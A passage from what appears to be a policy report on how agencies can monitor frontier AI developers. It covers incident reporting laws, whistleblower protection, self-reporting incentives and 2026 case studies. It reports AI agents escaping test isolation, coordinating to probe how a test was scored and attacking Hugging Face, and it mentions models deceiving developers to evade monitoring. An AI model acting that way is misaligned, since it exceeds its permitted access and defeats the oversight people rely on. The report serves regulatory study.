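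Governments have mixed goals as well. The Los Angeles Times reported that the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state's finances benefit from both companies, and its attorney general is suing one of them. An agency that asks how far a developer shares its goals should therefore be clear about what its own government wants.

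### The dispute over what reviewers may publish

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Another person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

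Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

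The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who works inside OpenAI in the spring could take trade secrets to Anthropic in the autumn. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluation teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, the way a company trained a model may be valuable to its rivals and also explain why the model deceives its users.

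A company can influence a review without vetoing anything, because evaluators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be gentle. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators said that they had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

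The dispute is good evidence that developers and the public want different things from disclosure. It is much weaker evidence about whether the companies want to keep dangerous models under control, because a company could want that and still prefer to keep an embarrassing report private. An agency can learn more from the details of a redaction request than from the fact that a company made one. A request to remove a training method may well protect a trade secret, whereas a request to soften a conclusion about safety protects the company's reputation.

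### Agreeing on catastrophe and disagreeing on its price

A developer and its regulator can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about how much delay, disclosure or expense is justified to prevent one. Much of that disagreement arises because the company would pay for only part of the harm.

Suppose a developer can postpone a launch by a month to look for a flaw and, if it finds one, remove it. The delay would cost the company $50 million. If the flaw exists and stays in the model, it will do $10 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. Leaving aside any other costs of the delay, the public is better off waiting if the chance of the flaw is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million. The company is better off waiting only if the chance is above 5%. The company and the regulator therefore both want to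 wait if the chance is 10%, but if it is 2%, the company prefers to launch while the regulator wants it to wait.

Competition widens this disagreement. If a rival would use the month to win $150 million of the company's business, the delay would cost the company $200 million, and waiting would make financial sense for the company only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 20%. The public's threshold hardly changes, because most of that business would only move from one company to another.

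The same logic applies to disclosure and security spending. If a company publishes a frank safety report, everyone can learn from it, but only that company gets the bad headlines. If it pays for better security, many of the people it protects are not its customers.

Some disagreements between regulators and developers are about facts. Altman and Pachocki have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI, because society will then learn to withstand its failures. They compared this to how seat belts and better roads made driving safer without stopping people from driving. A regulator might want the same safe future but think broad release makes it less likely. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement, but evidence about AI won't make a company value a stranger's losses as highly as its own.

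An agency should therefore judge, issue by issue, how closely a developer's goals match its own. It can rely more on the developer's own efforts where a failure would hurt the company, and check more where the harm would fall on others.

### What the agency does not know

The information an agency lacks has at least five parts: which systems exist, what they can do, how the company uses them internally, which safeguards work, and what even the company does not know. The size of each part varies between developers, and a law may reduce one without changing the others.

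An agency will find it hard to get even a list of a developer's systems. When a company sells a model, its users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine it, and an agency can learn from them no matter what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, one of the two models OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face was not available to the public. Customers therefore could not have reported anything odd about it beforehand.

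Governments can also miss a whole class of technology. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build many products. They propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, data and training methods. Some of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer.

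An agency can know that a model exists without knowing what the model can do. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies write detailed reports on capabilities and test results when they put a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a high-level description of its safety procedures. California and New York require large developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers do not have to send the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries.

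These descriptions also go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to count as material under the company's own criteria, but by March the system could be considerably more capable. Companies sell products in versions because customers want stability, and an agency can review each new version as it comes out. Internal systems often change without distinct versions, which leaves the agency no obvious time to review them.

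How a company uses a system matters as much as what the system can do. Developers often run "helpful-only" models internally, designed to comply with any request. They may also let a system read private code, run its own experiments, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. The California and New York laws require developers to review certain risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A model that ten engineers begin testing may be doing half their department's work within months, without anyone having decided to deploy it.

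An agency also needs to know which safeguards work, but a company's policy document can show only which ones the company intends to use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, an inspector who had read only OpenAI's description of its controls would have been wrongly reassured.

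*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, identified further gaps. One is how companies obtain their training data, which bears on copyright and on whether the data contains child abuse images or material planted by an attacker. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether a developer has protected its models against theft by its own employees. The public knows little about the conditions of tests before release, such as how long outside testers had with a model and who paid them.

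Developers disclosed least about what happens to their models after release. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed publicly. The average score was 47% for risks, 32% for the sources of data, 31% for measures to reduce risk, and 15% for the effects of models on society. These scores are two years old and measure what companies told the public rather than regulators, and state laws have since added some duties. The score for effects is low partly because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may not know who uses it or for what. An agency might learn more from the websites that host the downloads.

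### The circular jurisdiction problem

An agency usually first shows that a law covers an activity, then demands information, checks whether the company has complied, and acts if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment can block this process at the start. To show that the law applies, the agency may need to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But it often has no right to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

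Suppose a law covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. A company trains such a model and uses it only for its own research. The agency suspects the model is over the threshold and asks for the training records. The company replies that the agency has no authority over models below the threshold, but the agency needs those records to prove that this model is above it.

Kwon and Casper's main example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from developers of advanced systems. But the department could not request these from a company it doesn't know about. The bill also bans deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment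 as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a system the developer keeps in its custody. A company could break the law undetected for years unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

New York's RAISE Act partly addresses this problem by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state and renew every two years. Registration identifies the companies but not the systems inside them. California has no such register.

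The problem is less severe for the best-known developers, because regulators don't need a register to know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. If a law gives an agency power over a company, and not only over particular models, the agency can also demand a list of every system above a certain size. It still has to check whether the list is complete, which is a serious difficulty but not a circular one. The circular problem is worst for companies that nobody has identified as frontier developers, and for laws whose powers depend on facts about a particular model.

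Regulators can also use general legal powers. Around the start of October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He later sued under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to businesses outside AI. The state's own AI law was less useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the law's reporting duty, which covers a narrow class of incidents.

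However, Bonta's investigation began only after the attack, so general powers did not help him find the problem in advance. Legal demands also do not always produce the facts. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

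### When the developer does not know either

Demanding information works only if somebody has it. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, pointed out that people inside AI companies were still learning what their systems could do. She drew on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that cannot be measured. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire from records of thousands of fires, but nobody has comparable records for the behaviour of a new model.

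Howell objected that the EU's AI Act and the US executive order of 2023 assumed that developers could identify their systems' risks and choose suitable ways to manage them. She counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the European text, which mentioned uncertainty only in relation to the law itself. A company can complete a risk-management plan and still omit an important danger because no one has thought of it.

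Suppose an agency needs answers to 100 questions about a model. It can already answer 20, and the developer can answer 60, including those 20. If the developer discloses everything it knows, the agency can answer 60 questions, and 40 remain. Tougher disclosure laws or larger fines would not reduce the 40, because the developer doesn't know those answers either. Only research, testing or experience could provide them. If the developer had known 90 of the answers, disclosure would have left only 10 questions unanswered.

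When a developer knows something the agency doesn't, the problem is therefore mainly one of access and incentives, and disclosure can solve it. Disclosure alone isn't enough when neither of them knows, because that is a scientific problem. Bommasani and colleagues similarly wrote that what developers know limits the value of their transparency, and they recommended that outsiders assess the risks too.

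The science of evaluating AI models is still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure test results were a good guide to a model's behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She said the uncertainty grows when evaluators move from a single model to a system built around it, and grows again when many systems interact.

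A company can record information without understanding it. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs. A reporting duty could have brought the signs to light if employees saw and ignored them, but if the signs sat unread in a log, the company had nothing to report. OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An agency with a copy of the logs would have done better only if it had people able to read them.

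Outside investigators later faced this difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who examined the attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details. He also said that the field lacked good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing and why.

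Disclosure can still help indirectly when neither the developer nor the agency knows something, because it gives more people something to study. Governments sometimes know things that developers don't, such as how hostile states make weapons or attack networks. Kolt and colleagues suggest that when a company reports a new biological or cyber capability, government specialists could propose further tests. The new knowledge would come from those tests, which someone would have to run and pay for.

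A company may also prefer not to know about its system's faults. If it discovers one, it may have to fix it, report it and explain it in court, while a company that ran no test can honestly say that it found nothing. An agency that asks only for results therefore rewards companies for testing less. The agency should also ask which tests the company ran, what those tests could not have detected, and what result would have stopped the release.

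### Working through one developer

An agency can collect these judgements in a short table. Each row covers one matter on which a developer may be reliable or unreliable, regardless of its record on other matters.

| What to judge | Reasons to rely more on the developer | Reasons to check independently |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe | It gives up a launch after bad test results | It launches despite them |
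| Accepting delay | It waits even when rivals do not | It waits only after a scandal, or only if rivals wait |
| Disclosure and cost | Reviewers publish unwelcome findings | The company approves reports or limits access |
| Systems, capabilities and internal use | The agency has a full list and the test data | The agency has summaries, or learns of systems from the press |
| Safeguards | Outsiders have tried to defeat them | The company has only described them |
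| Shared ignorance | The company states what its tests cannot detect | Outsiders find failures before the company does |

OpenAI is a useful case because so much about it became public in 2026. The evidence suggests that it shares the regulator's goal of avoiding catastrophe. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and an escaped agent threatens OpenAI as well as the public. The strongest evidence against this is the claim in Bonta's lawsuit that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety made the July attack predictable. OpenAI has yet to answer that claim in court, but it told CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

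Agreement on delay is only partial. OpenAI stopped training, but after its agents had harmed another company. Nothing it did in 2026 shows that it would pause for long if its rivals continued and nobody was watching.

OpenAI's record is most mixed on disclosure. IBTimes UK reported that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no outsider could have produced. After reviewing its models' activity, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

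But OpenAI also limited its evaluators' access, and in October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a reposted copy of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. An agency that can't establish who is right should at least assume that other employees will now hesitate to talk to outsiders.

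The information deficit is large in every row. Regulators depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about its unreleased models, and the July attack showed that at least some of its safeguards did not work. A good part of the deficit is information that OpenAI also lacks, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI now accepts that it has such gaps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI wrote that its new assessors might "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

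OpenAI therefore falls into different cells of Waterman and Meier's table, depending on the issue. On preventing a known kind of disaster, the company shares the agency's goal and knows more, so the relationship resembles the cell called Plato's Republic. On publishing bad news, it looks more like the standard principal-agent model, because the company knows more and has reasons to keep quiet. On how hundreds of AI agents behave together, the two sides want the same thing and neither knows much, a combination Waterman and Meier called theocracy.

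These ratings could change quickly. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public. If they do, shareholders watching quarterly results will probably make a two-week pause in training harder to justify than it was in August 2026. An agency would then have to reconsider how much it could rely on OpenAI to accept delay.

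## Reactive monitoring: incident reports, whistleblowers and investigations

An agency that relies on reports needs somebody to notice a problem, work out that an AI system caused it, and tell an office that can act. In the summer of 2026, the first public warning of one incident came within three days, but the government took nearly three months to find out about another.

### From an alarm to an investigation

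The people who can report problems at a frontier developer have different information. The developer has records of what its systems did, although it may not have read them. Its employees may know that a manager saw a warning and carried on. A victim sees the damage but often can't tell what caused it. Outside researchers can examine a model that is on sale, but not one the company keeps for itself. Journalists depend mainly on tips from these people, and journalists matter most when an employee or a victim doesn't trust the official channels.

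In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the office to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. New York will have the same arrangement. An outside researcher who reports a dangerous fault therefore has no guarantee that an official will read the report.

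Officials also have to prioritize reports because they can't investigate them all. Suppose that on the same morning, a company reports an intrusion it has already stopped, an anonymous writer claims that a model is helping someone make a weapon, and forty customers complain that a chatbot was rude. The anonymous claim is the least reliable, but it describes the worst harm, and the danger may be continuing. A sensible official would check it first, perhaps by asking the model's developer to search its records that day. The intrusion report can wait a little longer if the company preserves the evidence.

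How an agency can respond to a report depends on its powers. The European Commission can demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services neither power, but the office can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency.

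Passing a report on can still be useful. Bommasani and colleagues argued that existing regulators would need no new powers over AI to deal with many of the risks that incident reports uncover. If a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, for example, a health regulator may already have authority to act. Reports about harms that no regulator can address would also show legislators where the law has gaps.

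### What developers must report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no specific deadline, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply, does. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

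The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for certain violations of fundamental rights. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because an attack can spread to new victims before officials learn of it.

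The initial report describes what happened, whom it harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. If the incident continues, the company must update the report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version includes an analysis of the root cause, which the company may not know in the first week. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

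The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on that duty does not cover general-purpose models.

California asks for much less detail and covers fewer incidents. A report needs the date, a short description, the reasons why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Four kinds of incident qualify:

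- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

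The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Only the fourth category doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

New York copied these definitions almost word for word but shortened the deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

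| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm to infrastructure, cybersecurity, people, rights, property or the environment | The four kinds of incident listed above | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
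| Start of the deadline | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Company discovers the incident | Company determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
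| Maximum penalty | 3% of annual sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Code discourages retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks | No provisions of its own |

The rules differ more in which incidents must be reported than in how quickly. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies its patient records, injuring nobody but causing $20 million in damage. A company following the EU Code would have to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California and New York, it probably wouldn't have to report the incident unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

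The two states penalize only large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under these provisions if it doesn't. For a company just above the threshold, California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of revenue, about a fifteenth of the EU's.

Each deadline also depends on what the company knows. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, although an analysis for the State Assembly described them as running from the incident itself. A company that discovers an April incident in August can therefore still report it on time in August. New York's wording is somewhat stricter, because the 72 hours can begin once the company has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it has not reached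 a conclusion. A court might still have to decide whether a company has "learned" something that sits unread in its logs.

Federal rules could later replace part of this system. California and New York can both accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard. New York would still require copies of those reports, but California would not, so its emergency office might have to rely on the federal government for information about companies based in California.

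It is too early to judge SB 53 by the number of reports it has produced. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary, a year after the law took effect. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. A low figure will also be hard to interpret, because the law leaves out most incidents in which nobody is hurt. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

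### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees can report problems their company would rather keep quiet, but they risk their jobs by doing so. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

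SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only some of the workforce. CalMatters (2025) reported that it covers employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law also includes those who manage or address that risk. An engineer who builds a shopping assistant and sees a test agent attacking another company is probably not covered. She can rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation. If the company's conduct is dangerous but legal, however, she may have no protection under either law. SB 53 also does not cover contractors who are not employees.

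SB 53's list of recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Whatever the truth about OpenAI's October dismissals, the law's new protection would not cover a disclosure made only to an evaluator, even if the evaluator was best able to understand it.

The law gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. An employee who sues need only show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other, legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to employees who use it, and report the disclosures to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses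 a director, the company need not show that director the complaint.

The EU Code covers more people but creates a weaker obligation. It applies to anyone who gives authorities information acquired through work for the company, which would include contractors. However, it lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside items such as staff surveys, so a signatory could argue that other evidence is enough to show such a culture. The AI Act separately applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act.

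From 2027, New York's act will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but it contains no whistleblower provisions, as Kwon and Casper note. An employee who reports that a company has missed the deadline will have to rely on the state's general labour law.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Four incidents from 2026 show how long it can take for someone to raise the alarm, and who does so. One involved access to a portal of Medicare, a public health-insurance scheme. The others were the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, breaches by Anthropic's models during tests, and a breach at Google. In the table, "by" means that the developer knew by that date but may have found out earlier.

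| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | By 10 September | Government: 10 September | The developer |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 20 July | Public: 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | Public: 30 July | Anthropic |
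| Google's breach | May | By September | Public: September | The press |

The government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. If the developer had known on the first day and each law had applied, its report would have been due on 21 June in New York, 23 June under the EU Code and 3 July in California. But the delay could still have been legal, because New York's act was not yet in force, California's covers few incidents without injuries, and every deadline starts only when the developer finds out.

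The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that a group of its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff know a great deal about AI. A school or a small charity might not have noticed the intrusion, and if it had, it would probably have blamed a human hacker.

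Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, two weeks after Hugging Face made its disclosure. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Hugging Face's disclosure may have led Anthropic to search its own records, though the timing alone cannot prove it. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

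Google confirmed its May breach only after the press reported it in September. A company that confirms a breach this way may have already told the people affected or judged the incident minor, so the late confirmation doesn't prove that it tried to hide the breach. But an agency that learns of a breach from a newspaper can't tell whether the company would ever have reported it.

No government agency found any of these incidents itself. This could be because agencies wait for alarms or because they searched in the wrong places. The table includes only incidents that became public. Outsiders had heard about very few of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, though many of those may have been trivial.

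### The investigations that followed

It is seldom possible to tell from an alarm alone what went wrong. Hugging Face could see that someone had entered its systems, but finding out how hundreds of agents inside OpenAI had come to take part required an investigation with access to OpenAI's records.

METR examined the attack with Redwood Research and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

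METR's explanation suggests that, to prevent similar incidents, OpenAI also needs to look at how agents communicate and how they behave when they don't know how a test will be scored. If the agents had been after the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on securing those. An agency that received only a short incident report, of the kind California requires, would not have learned the scale of the cooperation or the apparent reason for it.

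METR had no legal power to demand any of this. OpenAI invited it in and could have refused, and such voluntary access is a weak basis for investigating a company with something to hide. A public authority can compel answers, but it is usually slower and may understand less of what it receives. California served its subpoena on OpenAI about eleven weeks after the attack. When rivals release new models every few weeks, a company may have replaced the system under investigation before the investigators finish.

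The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating. An official confirmed on 30 September that its inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it, according to the timing reported in Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

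There has also been an inquiry in Australia. Authorities outside the United States face an additional difficulty because the developer's staff, computers and logs may all be in California. They can question local victims, but may need the company's cooperation or help from American officials to learn why its system behaved as it did.

### When alarms fail

Victims don't notice some incidents. If an AI system quietly copies a company's files, the company may not realize it because the originals are still there. Harm can also be spread so thinly that each person affected puts it down to bad luck, as when a faulty model makes slightly worse decisions about thousands of loans.

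The developer may not know about an incident either. To reduce this problem, the EU Code directs companies to check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases as well as their own records, and to make it easy for users and other businesses to report problems. This should help with products that have many users, but it would not have helped OpenAI much on 12 July, when most of the evidence was in its own logs.

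Employees may stay silent even when the law protects them, because the protection mostly consists of letting them sue after they have been dismissed. An employee may win two years later and still find that other developers won't hire her, which is a serious threat when there are only a handful of frontier developers. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees from losing money if a report delays a stock-market listing and lowers the value of their shares.

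Reactive monitoring can work well and still come too late to prevent harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that regulators approve frontier models before release, cites the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, an American medicine. In 1937 the manufacturer tested the new liquid drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped 633 crates. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory found that the drug contained a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what remained.

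The warning system seems to have worked well in this case. Doctors noticed the deaths and reported them, a competent laboratory found the cause, and the agency put almost its whole field staff to work, but more than 100 people still died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The inspectors could recover 234 gallons of the elixir, but no agency can collect the copies of a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them or a thief has taken them. For harms like these, an agency needs to hear about near misses. The EU Code covers near misses mainly when a company finds a pattern connected with a serious incident that it already has to report. In California and New York, developers usually don't have to report that a model nearly killed someone, unless the model deceived them in the process.

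### Why a company would report itself

In most of these cases the company knows more than anyone else, so an agency would like it to come forward. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the Harvard law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a lower penalty for those who report their own violations than for those who conceal them.

Let *s* be the fine for a concealed violation, *q* the chance that the authorities discover it, and *r* the fine for a company that reports itself. A company that cares only about its expected costs will report if:

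*r* < *q* × *s*

Suppose the fine for a concealed violation is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%. A company that says nothing pays $2 million on average. If the fine for a self-reported violation is $1.9 million, reporting is cheaper.

The lower fine hardly weakens deterrence. Before the offer, a company thinking of cutting corners expected the violation to cost it $2 million, and now it expects $1.9 million. The agency no longer has to search for the companies that come forward, so it can spend the money on finding the rest. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of facing a chance of a much larger one.

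American aviation has used a similar idea since 1976. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can send a confidential report to NASA within ten days. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty. The system excludes accidents and crimes, but it gives safety researchers thousands of accounts of near misses.

Reporting also has costs other than the fine, and these may matter more to an AI developer. Suppose news of the violation would cost the company $50 million in lost customers and lawsuits, however it came out. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $10 million fine, staying silent costs 20% of $60 million, or $12 million on average. Reporting costs $50 million even if the agency waives the fine, so the company would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 83%.

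Confidentiality changes this calculation. If the agency keeps the report secret and the company's other costs fall to $5 million, reporting costs $6.9 million with the reduced fine, less than $12 million. This is a good argument for SB 53's exemption from the public records law and for the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from the mistake and possible victims from protecting themselves. An agency can reduce some of this harm by publishing the lesson without the company's name, although there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess it.

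The state laws don't reduce fines for companies that report. They penalise companies for failing to report, which creates a similar incentive if the penalty is large enough. If the chance of discovery is 20%, California's maximum penalty of $1 million means that reporting saves a company at most $200,000 in expectation. A frontier developer could spend that much on legal advice about whether an incident must be reported. In the EU, the maximum for a company with annual sales of $10 billion is $300 million, so the expected saving at the same chance of discovery could reach $60 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it would make the expected saving $6 million, still far more than in California.

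A low fine for reporting also gives a company only a modest reason to look for undiscovered incidents. A company could lower *q* by keeping fewer logs, so rules on record-keeping support self-reporting. The EU Code, for instance, calls for companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, though this helps only once they have identified an incident.

A lower fine for reporting cannot replace detection either. If the chance of discovery in the original example falls from 20% to 1%, the company will report only if the fine for reporting is below $100,000, which would deter very little. If the chance falls to zero, even a fine of zero would not make reporting cheaper than staying silent. Victims, employees and journalists all raise *q*, as do officials who test models and inspect companies without waiting for a sign of trouble. When a failure stays inside the company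 and no official is looking, *q* depends almost entirely on whether an employee discloses it.

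## Rule-based monitoring: written duties, disclosures and audits

An agency that checks whether a company meets written duties does not have to wait for a complaint. It can ask for a document by a fixed date and act if the document is late, incomplete or false. How much the agency learns depends on what the duty requires, and some duties are much easier to write than others when the agency knows less than the company.

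### Three kinds of rule

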